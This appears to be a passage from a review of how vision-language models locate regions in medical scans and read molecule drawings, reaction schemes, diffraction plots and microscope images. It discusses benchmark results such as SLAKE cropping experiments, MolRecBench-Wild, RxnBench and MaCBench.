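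But a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used the attention ratio on questions about text in photographs and found that models attended to the correct region about equally strongly whether their answers were right or wrong. The models lacked visual detail. When the team added an enlarged crop of the correct region to the full picture, accuracy on the smallest targets rose from 65.8 to 75.6 per cent for GPT-4o and from 39.4 to 70.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

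Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty finding the relevant region limits models on medical images. They support this with VGRefine, a method that needs no further training. It averages the attention maps of the 20 model components that best matched the true bounding boxes on photographs, identifies the half of the image with the least attention, and stops the question's words from drawing on that half in one layer of the model. With VGRefine, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's score on the closed questions in four medical datasets rose from 65.3 to 68.4 per cent.

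VGRefine's gain is real, but it may not come from focusing on the right region. The method never receives the correct location, and the average stayed between 68.0 and 68.4 per cent whether the team discarded 30 or 90 per cent of the image. If the model had benefited from concentrating on the right region, the amount discarded should probably have mattered more. The gain was also 6.9 points on PathVQA but only 0.4 on SLAKE, which has many questions about organs. Discarding random areas of the same size would show how much the choice of area contributes.

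### Cropping to the correct box

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a correct location directly by supplying it themselves. They selected the 589 SLAKE test questions about organs, abnormalities, position and size, cropped each image to the true box, and gave the model only the crop. Because the box is an oracle box, the model can't fail by looking in the wrong place. These are the percentages of closed questions answered correctly:

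| Model | Full image | Crop to the true box | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 66.8 | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 66.8 | −11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 64.3 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | −0.9 |

Scores on the open questions also fell for all four models, by 3.7 to 8.6 points. The crop narrowed the gap between the models from 24 points to 7. GPT-5.1 lost the least, but it also had the lowest score with the full image.

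Three of the four models also scored lower on closed questions across all of SLAKE when they first drew a box and then answered from that crop. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1 to 70.6 per cent. Most of the boxes were poor. Replacing them with the true ones raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 4 points and lowered those of the two GPT models by 1 to 2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen and colleagues used the true boxes only for the anatomy questions. Still, if poor boxes had been the main problem, all four models should have gained clearly.

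Chen and colleagues think the crop hurts because it removes the surrounding anatomy, which radiologists and models use to work out which side of the body they are looking at and how organs relate to each other. This is plausible, and almost certain for some questions. A tight crop of a lung lesion doesn't show which lung it is in, and "What is the largest organ in the picture?" makes little sense once the picture contains one organ. But questions about position and size need the rest of the image by definition, so the experiment is less informative about the general assumption. Scoring the questions about abnormalities separately would be a fairer test.

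Besides removing context, cropping changes the size and shape of the picture, and a rectangle of liver without a body around it is unlike most images a model has trained on. Chen and colleagues name two controls they didn't run. One would keep the true box and widen the margin around it in steps. If accuracy rose steadily with the margin, lost context would probably explain the drop in accuracy from cropping. The other would crop a region of the same size at a random place. If that lowered accuracy as much as the correct crop, the models would be getting almost nothing from the contents of the crop.

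A third useful control would be to ask the same 589 questions without any image. GPT-5.5's score with the crop was 79 per cent of its score with the full image, and Asadi and colleagues found that models keep 70 to 80 per cent of their benchmark scores with no image. Some of the cropped scores may therefore be mostly guesswork.

### Marking the region and keeping the rest

Other teams have tried giving the model the location along with the full picture. In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a small model to choose a crop for another VLM. On four sets of questions about documents and text in photographs, the VLM averaged 50.2 per cent with the full image, 48.6 with the crop alone and 52.6 with both. This fits the explanation that cropping hurts because it removes context, at least for this kind of picture.

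The VLM answered more questions correctly with crops that had a lower IoU with boxes people had drawn. It answered 53.5 per cent correctly when one version of the cropping model, with an IoU of 0.18, supplied the crops, and 57.1 per cent with another version whose IoU was only 0.13. The second version drew larger boxes, which covered on average 85 per cent of the true region instead of 51. For answering a question, a generous box that includes the target is better than a tight one that cuts part of it off, so ranking models by IoU may put them in the wrong order for this purpose.

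For medical images, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance*, kept the full image and added the names and coordinates of relevant regions to the prompt. The segmentation program MedSAM supplied the regions. Across six models and two groups of test sets, this raised accuracy on closed questions by 1.9 points on average. Random boxes made the answers worse, which suggests that the models used the coordinates. They also reduced the image tokens outside the region to a tenth of their strength, which worked best on questions about anatomy. For Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy on those questions rose from 78.6 to 80.3 per cent on the sets that include SLAKE. These gains are small, but Chen and colleagues found losses.

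Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, came closer to the missing control. They made 2,494 multiple-choice questions about ultrasound, X-ray, endoscopy and CT images, each with a correct mask of the relevant region. A program can draw the same mask in different ways, such as an outline, arrow, crop or enlarged inset. In one breast ultrasound, the model answered wrongly when given a box or a crop and correctly when given an outline, although all three marked the correct location. The outline probably helped because it shows the shape of the lesion.

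Correct masks also turned some right answers into wrong ones, which would rarely happen if a model made good use of a correct location. Huang and colleagues address this with TUNE, a procedure in which the model chooses what to segment and how to draw it, answers with and without the mask, and picks one answer if the two differ. On SLAKE questions, TUNE corrected 7.5 per cent of the answers and spoiled 2.6 per cent, while the other ways of using masks corrected fewer and spoiled more.

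Marking the target helps much more when finding it is the hard part. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used crowded scenes with an average of 48 similar objects around each target. A question might be about the blue-handled bottle on the top shelf of the rightmost rack. Marking the target, so that the model didn't have to find it from such a description, raised accuracy by about 15.5 points. A slice shows only one liver, but it may show several similar vertebrae or liver lesions. A correct box might help more with questions about one of those than it does on SLAKE.

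### Training on answers, boxes or both

To test whether training on one ability affects the other, Chen and colleagues compared three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the first only on questions and answers, and the other two on the same questions and answers plus location requests. One of those two was the copy with the shuffled boxes, and the other got 1,391 requests with the true boxes, about 15 per cent of its training examples.

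| Training | Average IoU | Acc@0.5 (%) | SLAKE open (%) | SLAKE closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 64.6 |
| Answers only | no readable boxes | 0.0 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 0.2 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Answers and true boxes | 0.39 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

The copy trained only on answers produced no readable boxes for the 418 requests, replying instead with phrases such as "Left Lung". A second run from a different random starting point had the same result. The model may still be able to find a lung and have only stopped writing coordinates. But it wouldn't help a user check its answers against the image, and its SLAKE scores don't reflect this problem.

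Nearly half of the images in the location test had also appeared in the training questions. On the unseen images, the copy trained on true boxes had an average IoU of 0.36 and an Acc@0.5 of 36.4 per cent, the latter about twice that of the best untrained model. It also improved on small targets, with an IoU of 0.24 on the smallest quarter, compared with 0.10 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best untrained model there. It also learned to leave out the box when a question wasn't about position, and did so for 93 per cent of those questions. All these images come from SLAKE, so the model might locate organs less well in scans from other sources.

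The last two columns of the table matter most for the assumption that better localisation brings better answers. Localisation ranged from useless to better than any commercial model in the study, while answer accuracy barely changed. Training with the true boxes scored 3 points higher on open questions and 1.3 points higher on closed ones than training on answers alone. But the second run of answer-only training scored 83.0 and 80.1 per cent, so chance alone could explain both gains. The model evidently learned to answer SLAKE's questions without needing to locate the organs.

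Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained models on each image together with copies that had segmented regions coloured in or the background blacked out, then tested them on the original images alone. Every model they compared with and without this training did better with it on both VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Scores rose more on questions about position than on questions about which structures are present. For LLaVA-Med, the gains were 5.6 and 4.7 per cent respectively.

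However, Farooq and colleagues also changed how the model compresses the image and how it learns to match images with text. For one small model, all the changes together raised the VQA-RAD score from 55.4 to 61.6 per cent, while the coloured and masked copies alone raised it only to 57.3. They didn't ask the models for boxes, so it's unknown whether those that answered better could also locate structures better.

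### A million scans with automatic boxes

Chen and colleagues' training set was small and came mostly from one source. Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026) asked the same question on a far larger scale in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology*. Their dataset, RefRad2D, pairs 1.2 million CT and MRI slices with text from ten years of reports at a university hospital. A language model removed comparisons with earlier scans, such as "lesion has grown". Another translated the German text into English, and the team trained on both languages.

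Software drew all the boxes. TotalSegmentator outlined the organs in the full scans, and a language model listed the structures that each text mentions. If a structure appeared in both the text and the slice, a program converted its mask into a box. This produced 236,157 slices with text and boxes. Their model, RadGrounder, has about 3 billion parameters and writes coordinates as part of its text. About 19 per cent of its training slices had boxes, close to the 15 per cent share of location examples in Chen and colleagues' mixture.

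Training on boxes did not measurably reduce RadGrounder's accuracy in answering questions. On 2,000 test samples from the same hospital, it answered 94.6 per cent of the closed questions correctly, compared with 94.5 for a version trained without boxes. On open questions, RadGrounder scored 60.1 and the version without boxes scored 60.3. The margins of error are about 1.5 points for closed questions and 2.6 for open ones, so training on boxes could still have reduced accuracy slightly. A version that drew masks instead of boxes answered the questions as well or slightly better.

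Salcan and colleagues emphasise that drawing boxes didn't make the model's answers worse, which is useful for anyone who wants answers that a doctor can check. But the boxes didn't improve the answers either, although the model learned to draw them reasonably well. Its average overlap score was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 that also penalises naming the wrong structure.

One reason may be that the boxes mark anatomy rather than disease. In one example, the report describes a lesion of about 6 millimetres in the lower lobe of the left lung. RadGrounder's box overlaps the reference with a score of 0.95, but the reference is almost certainly a box around the whole lobe, since TotalSegmentator's list of organs includes lung lobes but no lesions. Such a box shows a doctor where to start looking but gives the model little help in deciding what the lesion is. Training with lesion boxes at this scale,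 which Salcan and colleagues name as a next step, might affect the answers more.

### Comparing models with one another

The strongest evidence that the two abilities go together comes from comparing different models. In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a phrase such as "pneumothorax" and don't write text. The tests used chest X-rays from seven collections, with 36 findings and 12,601 cases. For each finding, the researchers also computed a heat map of the image areas that best matched the phrase and checked whether its hottest point fell inside the region radiologists had marked.

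The models that classified findings better also had better heat maps. Across the seven models, classification performance accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in pointing accuracy (R² = 0.92). On the ChestX-ray14 collection, the original CLIP pointed correctly 7.4 per cent of the time, and CARZero, a model trained on chest X-rays, did so 61.6 per cent of the time.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result, but Luo and colleagues compared different models, while Chen and colleagues changed the input or training of a given model. Training on chest X-rays probably improves both classification and heat maps, which would produce a strong correlation even if neither ability depended on the other. With only seven models, two of which are poor at both tasks, a few large differences can also dominate the result.

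In a CLIP-style model, the heat map and the classification score come from the same comparison between image and phrase, so they are likely to improve together. A VLM writes its box in a separate reply, so the box need not match what the model used for its answer. No model in *XBench* had to work from a crop, so none lost context.

Chen and colleagues' own scores show the same pattern more weakly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were the best at both drawing boxes and answering SLAKE's closed questions, but the other models ranked differently on the two tasks. For example, GPT-5.1 drew better boxes than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 12 points lower on the questions. Across the six VLMs with both scores, the R² between the two is about 0.4.

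The link also varies by finding within a single model. Luo and colleagues report that the models classified small findings well but located them poorly. On the VinDr-CXR collection, the hottest point on CARZero's heat map was in the right place for 76 per cent of enlarged hearts, 38 per cent of nodules and masses, 33 per cent of pneumothoraces and 26 per cent of calcifications. Either the model often recognises a pneumothorax from something outside the area the radiologists marked, such as a chest tube, or the heat map poorly reflects what the model uses.

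## Reading molecules and reactions from drawings

A model can often answer a question about a scan without locating the organ. Transcribing a molecule from a drawing without identifying its parts is much harder, because the answer consists of the atoms and bonds, and a single error makes it a different molecule. The main exception is a famous molecule such as caffeine, which a model might recognise as a whole and write from memory.

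### From a drawing to a string

Carvone, which gives spearmint its smell, is a fairly simple example. Chemists draw it as a six-sided ring with one double side. A short line sticks out from the ring at one end of the double side. The neighbouring corner that isn't part of the double side has a double line to the letter O. The corner opposite the short line has a Y-shaped group with one double arm.

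The only letter in the drawing of carvone is O. The ten carbon atoms are the corners and line ends. The hydrogens aren't drawn, so the reader has to add enough to give every carbon four bonds. The result is a molecular graph, which is a list of atoms and the bonds between them. Without the hydrogens, carvone's graph has 11 atoms and 11 bonds, three of them double.

A SMILES string writes the graph on one line by walking along the bonds. Carvone is `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`, which breaks down as follows:

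- `CC1` is the short line and the ring corner it comes from. The 1 marks where the ring will close.
- `=CC` is the other end of the double side and the next corner.
- `[C@H]` is the corner that holds the Y-shaped group.
- `(CC1=O)` is a branch with the last two corners. The second 1 closes the ring, and `=O` is the oxygen.
- `C(=C)C` is the Y.

A charge appears in a drawing as a small plus or minus beside an atom, and in SMILES as a sign inside square brackets, as in `[O-]`.

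The `@` sign records the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement, which the drawing shows with a solid or dashed wedge from the ring to the Y. Swapping one wedge for the other changes `@` to `@@` and turns the molecule into its mirror image, which smells of caraway. A model that mistakes the wedge for a plain line leaves out the sign, so its string could mean either molecule.

### Scoring a molecule

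A molecule has many valid SMILES strings because the string can start at any atom. Ethanol can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`. Testers therefore use software such as RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, to convert the model's string and the reference to a standard form. The answer is an exact match if the results are identical. A string is invalid if it can't describe a molecule, for example because a ring never closes.

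Exact match gives no credit for near misses, so many testers also report Tanimoto similarity. They first compute a fingerprint for each molecule, which lists the small patterns in it, each made up of an atom and its surroundings out to a few bonds. If A and B are the two lists,

Tanimoto similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is IoU applied to patterns instead of pixels. The usual fingerprint ignores wedges, so the spearmint and caraway molecules score exactly 1. Including the wedges makes little difference. If each molecule has 30 patterns and the wedge changes one of them, the two share 29 of 31 distinct patterns and score 0.94.

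The chemical VLM in *MolSight* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reached an average similarity of 0.998 on 5,000 drawings but got only 81 per cent of the molecules exactly right. In one run, 726 of its 810 errors were stereochemical, meaning the model had the atoms and bonds almost entirely right but the three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It correctly read 98 per cent of the molecules drawn without wedges or similar marks, but only 48 per cent of those with them.

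Neither measure includes atom positions, so neither shows where in the drawing a model went wrong. Some programs give the pixel position of every atom, so a person can lay the predicted graph over the drawing and compare the two atom by atom.

### Structure-recognition software

Programs that convert drawings of molecules into strings or graphs are older than VLMs. OSRA uses hand-written rules to find lines and letters. DECIMER, a neural network, converts the picture directly into a SMILES string. MolScribe, another neural network, first lists the atoms with their positions, then predicts whether each pair of atoms is bonded and the type of bond, including solid and dashed wedges.

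Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OCSU*, compared such programs on several sets of drawings. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Program | Patent drawings | Slightly rotated or skewed patent drawings | Journal drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRA | 87.4 | 4.6 | 55.3 |
| DECIMER | 41.1 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| MolScribe | 92.6 | 65.0 | 71.3 |

OSRA's rules fail almost completely when the drawing is slightly crooked. Wedges are hard for all the programs. DECIMER's score on the distorted drawings rises from 47.9 to 80.4 per cent if wedges are ignored in the scoring, and MolScribe correctly read only 39.1 per cent of the journal molecules that have wedges. Fan and colleagues raised that to 42.2 per cent by making the program re-examine any atom for which its confidence was below 80 per cent.

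A VLM writes the SMILES string as text, just as it writes a bounding box, with no separate stage for atoms and bonds. Developers usually build a VLM for this task by further training a general model such as Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of drawings and strings, according to *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026). Such a model can also answer questions about the molecule, which MolScribe can't do.

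*MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 5,029 drawings from about 820 recent papers. Many have coloured backgrounds, arrows or text running into the molecule, or unusual chemistry such as metal complexes. The table gives the percentage of correct SMILES strings.

| System | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | specialist program | 41.1 |
| GTR-Mol-VLM | VLM trained to read structures | 40.4 |
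| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general VLM | 30.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | general VLM | 25.6 |
| DECIMER | specialist program | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 | general VLM | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | general VLM | 7.9 |
| ChemVLM | VLM trained on chemistry | 4.8 |

MolScribe's 92.6 per cent on patents was therefore a poor guide to its performance on real papers. Some errors are mundane, such as DECIMER reading "Ph" (a phenyl ring) as "Pb" (lead). The general models here date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that current ones would do better.

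Yang and colleagues also asked for the full graph, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 13.0 per cent. Part of that drop may come from the scoring. Gemini labelled the bonds of a benzene ring as aromatic, which is chemically correct but counts as an error because the drawing shows alternating single and double bonds.

### The same molecule as text

If a model fails on a drawing, it may have misread the picture or misunderstood the molecule. Giving it the same molecule as text shows which.

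Models now reason well about molecules in text. According to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, GPT-5 answered 107 of 108 questions about the shortest path between two points in a molecule using only SMILES strings, from which it had to reconstruct the graph.

*MolLangBench*, by Cai, Bai and colleagues (ICLR 2026), is a broader test that supports strings, images and graphs as input. Models must identify parts of a molecule from a description in words, edit a molecule as instructed, or generate one from a description. GPT-5, the best model, scored 86.2 per cent on recognition, 85.5 per cent on editing and 43.0 per cent on generation. Cai and colleagues call the recognition and editing tasks intuitively simple for people. Generation was much harder, probably because every part of the molecule has to be right at once. These headline scores don't separate the kinds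 of input, so they don't show how much worse a model does when it gets an image.

Fan and colleagues used a language model that writes a description of a molecule from its SMILES string, and scored the descriptions with METEOR, a measure of word overlap. The score fell from 68.1 with the correct string to 58.1 with a string that their own program had read from the drawing. The drawings were clean and computer-made, so the score would probably fall further with scans from papers.

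### Does naming the parts first help?

In the same experiment, a VLM that described the molecule directly from the drawing also scored 58.1, so writing out the structure first did not change the score. Other teams have still built chemical VLMs on the idea that a model should work out what a drawing contains before it answers. For example, *ChemVLR* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting reasoning into the perception stage.

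GTR-Mol-VLM moves through the molecule atom by atom, writing down the graph as it goes. It scored 40.4 per cent on the drawings from papers, compared with 4.8 per cent for ChemVLM. But the two models differ in many other ways, including how much they trained on reading structures.

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with MolSight, which adds two components to Qwen3-VL. One predicts which image tokens hold atoms that share a bond, and the other matches tokens to atom labels. The 8-billion-parameter model got 80.7 per cent of the molecules exactly right. A version without either component got 65.0 per cent when trained on the same extra data, so finding the atoms and bonds explicitly added about 16 points. Without that extra stage of training, the version lacking both components got 50.0 per cent.

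However, MolSight receives an SVG file as well as a picture. The file is a text description of the drawing that lists every letter and line with its coordinates. Wang and colleagues used RDKit to produce both the picture and the file from the correct molecule. A plain version of the model trained without the pictures still got 46.0 per cent right, only 4 points less than the same version trained with them. Much of MolSight's success may therefore come from reading the file. This makes the comparison with MolScribe unfair, because MolScribe had to work from pixels. Scanned papers also don't come with SVG files.

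### Reaction schemes

*RxnBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,525 multiple-choice questions about 305 reaction schemes from journal papers. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions, and doctoral students in organic chemistry checked and rewrote them. They made the wrong options hard to rule out, for instance by offering the mirror image of the right molecule, or the right molecule with a group moved to a neighbouring position.

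A separate set of 540 questions covers 108 whole papers. Each question has four options. Any number of them can be right, including none, and the model must choose exactly the right ones. There are 16 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 6 per cent of the time.

| Model | All scheme questions (%) | Questions on recognising structures (%) | Whole papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2 | 90.3 | 46.3 |
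| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6 | 74.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 83.6 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 91.8 | 84.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 52.2 | 14.1 |

Over a third of the scheme questions only require reading text in the figure, such as a temperature or a yield. Every model in the table did worst on the 134 structure questions, which ask which SMILES string fits a molecule in the scheme. Choosing a string is still easier than writing one. GPT-5 chose the right string 83.6 per cent of the time but wrote a correct one for only 19.7 per cent of Yang and colleagues' drawings. The two tests use different drawings, but the gap resembles the one in MMBU between choosing a box and writing one.

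Molecular structures are also the main difficulty when models read whole papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.8 per cent of the questions about text, tables and images in context, but only 36.5 per cent of those that depended on structures. Low resolution may contribute. Li and colleagues converted the pages to images at 144 dots per inch, so a 5-millimetre bond is about 28 pixels long, roughly the width of one image token.

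### The chemistry olympiad without its pictures

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, tested 40 models on 473 questions from US olympiad papers, each with four possible answers and a picture, such as a table, a chart, apparatus or a molecule. GPT-5 scored 93.2 per cent, and the best model with downloadable weights scored 58.2. ChemVLM scored about 30, not much better than guessing, despite its training in chemistry. The exams are public, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. On the 2025 national exam, GPT-5 scored 86.3 per cent, compared with an estimated 44.6 for the students, but that exam has only 16 questions with pictures.

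Cui and colleagues then removed the pictures from the questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, scored 2.4 points higher on the local exams. In their own summary, *AI vs. the Olympiad*, they call this perhaps the most counter-intuitive result and explain that small models pick up misleading cues from diagrams. In another chemistry test, according to Peking University, images helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but often distracted GPT-4o.

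The olympiad results are weak evidence that pictures distract models. The 2.4-point gain from removing them is roughly five questions, and the model that gained was close to guessing either way. Stronger models did much worse without the pictures. o4-mini's score fell by 35.8 points on the local exams and 41.3 on the national ones, and GPT-5-nano's fell by 33.3 and 40.9. These drops show that both models were using the pictures. Both still scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some questions can be answered from the text alone.

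Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 48.3 to 74.6 per cent on the local exams. It barely changed the scores of o4-mini and GPT-5-nano, which already reason before they answer.

### Whole reactions and the errors that remain

In newer tests, models must extract every reaction from a figure. The figure typically shows one general reaction with the letter R in place of part of the molecule, followed by a table or grid of products showing what R was in each experiment. To write down one reaction, the model has to read the R group off the product and put it back into the starting material. It may also need to find the temperature or solvent in a footnote.

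Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RxnExBench*, collected 266 of these figures with 3,565 reactions. In the most lenient scoring, a reaction counts only if all its starting materials, products and reagents match exactly. In the strictest, the catalyst, solvent, temperature and other conditions must match too. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

| Model | Molecules only | With all conditions |
|---|---|---|
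| GPT-5.5 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 scored 33.5 on figures that a reader can work through from top to bottom and 16.9 on those that require putting R groups back. The comparison did not include GPT-6 models or Claude models newer than Opus 4.6, so current models may well do better. When Sun and colleagues supplied the correct molecular structures, models still made many errors, mostly in combining information from different parts of the figure and in chemical reasoning. Better reading of molecules alone therefore wouldn't eliminate these errors.

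Splitting the work into steps can help a great deal, as it did for outlining lesions. In *RxnMiner*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a program that lets a model call tools repeatedly, and tested it on 603 figures. One tool reads the structures, another fills in the R groups by fixed rules, and the agent redraws the results to compare them with the figure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored an F1 of 21.0 per cent when it answered directly and 71.0 with the agent. Kimi K3, the best model when answering directly, scored 40.0. A general agent without the chemistry tools raised Qwen's score to 59.6, so most of its gain came from working in steps. But the general agent cut GLM 5.3 Flash's score from 31.0 to 15.5.

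Stereochemistry remains a problem even with the tools. When the scoring ignored it, Qwen's score with the agent rose from 71.0 to 78.0. Hu and colleagues then ran the agent on about 10,000 figures and collected 88,202 reactions, which nobody has checked by hand. RDKit could read 25,223 of the 25,225 molecule strings in a sample, but it would also read a string with the wrong stereochemistry.

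## Finding patterns in spectra, diffraction plots and microscope images

Spectra, diffraction plots and microscope images are measurements. They don't use symbols with agreed meanings, as structure drawings do, so the model has to find the relevant feature and turn it into a value.

A tester may ask a model for the position of a peak in a plot or for the order of the peaks by height. Ranking the peaks doesn't require exact values, but the model has to compare the heights of several peaks without mixing them up.

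Microscope images have no axes, so the model has to measure against a scale bar. If a bar marked 500 nanometres is 100 pixels long and a particle is 62 pixels wide, the particle measures 310 nanometres. A model that judges the bar to be 95 pixels long gets 326 nanometres, and one that misreads the unit as micrometres gets an answer a thousand times too large.

Some features have almost no width. Most metals consist of small crystals called grains, and a grain boundary, where two of them meet, may appear as a thin dark line or only as a change of grey. A bounding box around it would mostly contain the grains on either side.

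Testers rarely ask models for coordinates in spectra, diffraction plots or microscope images. Instead, they check a numerical answer or offer a list of options. A wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from missing knowledge.

### One diffraction question, step by step

Suppose a model receives the diffraction plot of silicon and has to name the type of crystal structure. Working it out properly would go like this:

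1. The model reads the numbers along the horizontal axis.
2. It finds the tallest peak and reads the angle below it, 28.4 degrees. The next two peaks by height are at 47.3 and 56.1 degrees.
3. It converts each angle into a distance between layers of atoms with Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ. Here λ is the X-ray wavelength (1.54 ångströms for a copper source), d is the distance, and θ is half the angle on the axis. The tallest peak gives a distance of 3.14 ångströms.
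4. It compares the values of sin² θ for the three peaks, which are in the ratio 3 : 8 : 11. This ratio points to the diamond structure.
5. It checks for a peak near 33 degrees, where a face-centred cubic crystal of the same size would have one. Copper has this structure. The plot shows nothing there, so the answer is the diamond structure.

The model reads the angles from the image in step 2, and steps 3 and 4 are physics and arithmetic. In step 5 it uses the image again, but only a model that knows what to expect would look in the right place. So vision and knowledge are not completely separate even in this simple case.

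A model trained on many diffraction patterns could skip most of this analysis and link a peak at 28.4 degrees directly to silicon. A correct final answer can also hide a reading error. A model that mistakes silicon for germanium will still identify the structure correctly, because both have the diamond structure.

### The same peaks as a picture and as text

Alampara and colleagues tested parts of this chain separately in MaCBench, a set of 1,155 multiple-choice and numeric-answer questions, each reviewed by several scientists. The four models they tested were released in 2024 and are long outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 57 per cent, GPT-4o 54 per cent and Llama 3.2 90B 36 per cent, while random choice scored 21 per cent.

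For some tasks, the team also gave the models the same information as text. A diffraction pattern became a list of angles and intensities. As with drawn molecules and their SMILES strings, the comparison separates misreading from misunderstanding. These are the average scores of the four models, in per cent:

| Diffraction task | Plot as an image | Peaks as text |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the tallest peak | 74 | 100 |
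| Order of the three tallest peaks | 28 | 37 |
| Type of crystal | 38 | 56 |
| Crystalline or amorphous (no regular order) | 69 | not tested |

Random choice scored between 23 and 35 per cent on these tasks.

All four models found the tallest peak every time when given the data as numbers, so their mistakes on this task came from the image. Llama accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, scoring 30 per cent with the image. It scored 75 per cent on the same kind of plot when the question explained how to find the peak, so part of its problem was not knowing what to look for.

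When ranking the peaks, the models were close to guessing with the plot and did only a little better with the list. Alampara and colleagues attribute the gap between 74 and 28 per cent to the extra reasoning steps that ranking requires. That explanation fits the result with the list better than poor vision does, but it's odd that models couldn't put three numbers in order. The average with plainer wording was no better, at 26 per cent. Something else about these questions may have confused the models.

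Models' scores for naming the type of crystal rose by 17 points with the list. They still got nearly half the questions wrong when given perfect readings, so a lack of knowledge limited them at least as much as poor vision. Each diffraction task has only 20 questions, though, so one question moves a model's score by 5 points.

Alampara and colleagues found higher scores with text than with images in every task they compared, but on tables of material compositions the models did slightly better with images once the scores are corrected for guessing. The average score on these tables was 53 per cent with an image and 72 per cent with text. Random choice scored 29 per cent on the image version and 63 per cent on the text version, so the text questions must have been much easier to guess.

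The team also checked whether models might be recalling famous crystals when shown drawings of crystal structures. They counted Google results for each crystal's name and found that models were right more often about the well-known ones. This was true even for counting the kinds of atom in the drawing, which should need no outside knowledge. The models may be relying on memory, or they may do better because well-known crystals, such as table salt, tend to be simple and easy to draw.

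MaCBench's results on molecules are similar. The models matched hand-drawn molecules to the right name or string about 80 per cent of the time, but named the relationship between two similar molecules correctly only 24 per cent of the time, against 14 for guessing. Alampara and colleagues also give 24 per cent for assigning stereochemistry, barely above the 22 expected from guessing. However, their detailed scores for that task average 47 per cent, which is still weak but better than guessing, so the 24 is probably the gain over guessing.

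### Measuring and recognising in microscope images

In MaCBench's data interpretation tasks, the models scored lowest on atomic force microscope images, averaging 24 per cent over 50 questions. They often failed to measure widths and lengths although the images had clear legends. Adding details about the legend and scale to the question left the average unchanged. This suggests that the models understood what a scale bar is but couldn't measure against it.

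By default, however, MaCBench accepts a numeric answer only if it is within 1 per cent of the correct value, though it allows up to 5 per cent for some kinds of question. If the default applied here, a model would have to measure the 62-pixel particle above to within about 0.6 pixels, and a person judging by eye would fail too. A wider tolerance would show whether the models' answers were close or far off.

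*Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of materials images with MatCha, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on 21 tasks, including identifying the instrument, classifying defects, judging the size of grains and analysing diffraction peaks. GPT-4o wrote 994 of the questions from figures in journals on the Nature platform, and two doctoral candidates in materials science reviewed them. The other 506 come from three labelled collections of electron microscope images.

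Doctoral researchers answered 88.9 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 59.1 per cent, and random choice scored 24.7. Without the images, GPT-4o scored 34.3 per cent, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the images. GPT-4o's reported scores on the questions from journals are inconsistent, though. It scored between 66 and 86 per cent in each of the four groups of tasks, but its overall score is given as 62.6, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the groups by size gives about 72.5, so the real gap to the researchers may be about ten points smaller on these questions.

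The models were best at naming the instrument and its purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 86 per cent of these questions right, close to the researchers' 90. They were much worse on the labelled microscope images:

| Task | Questions | Random choice (%) | Best model (%) | Doctoral researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of a titanium alloy | 267 | 34.8 | 69.7 | 94.8 |
| Type of defect | 33 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 87.9 |
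| Main component of a steel | 206 | 15.5 | 46.6 | 81.6 |

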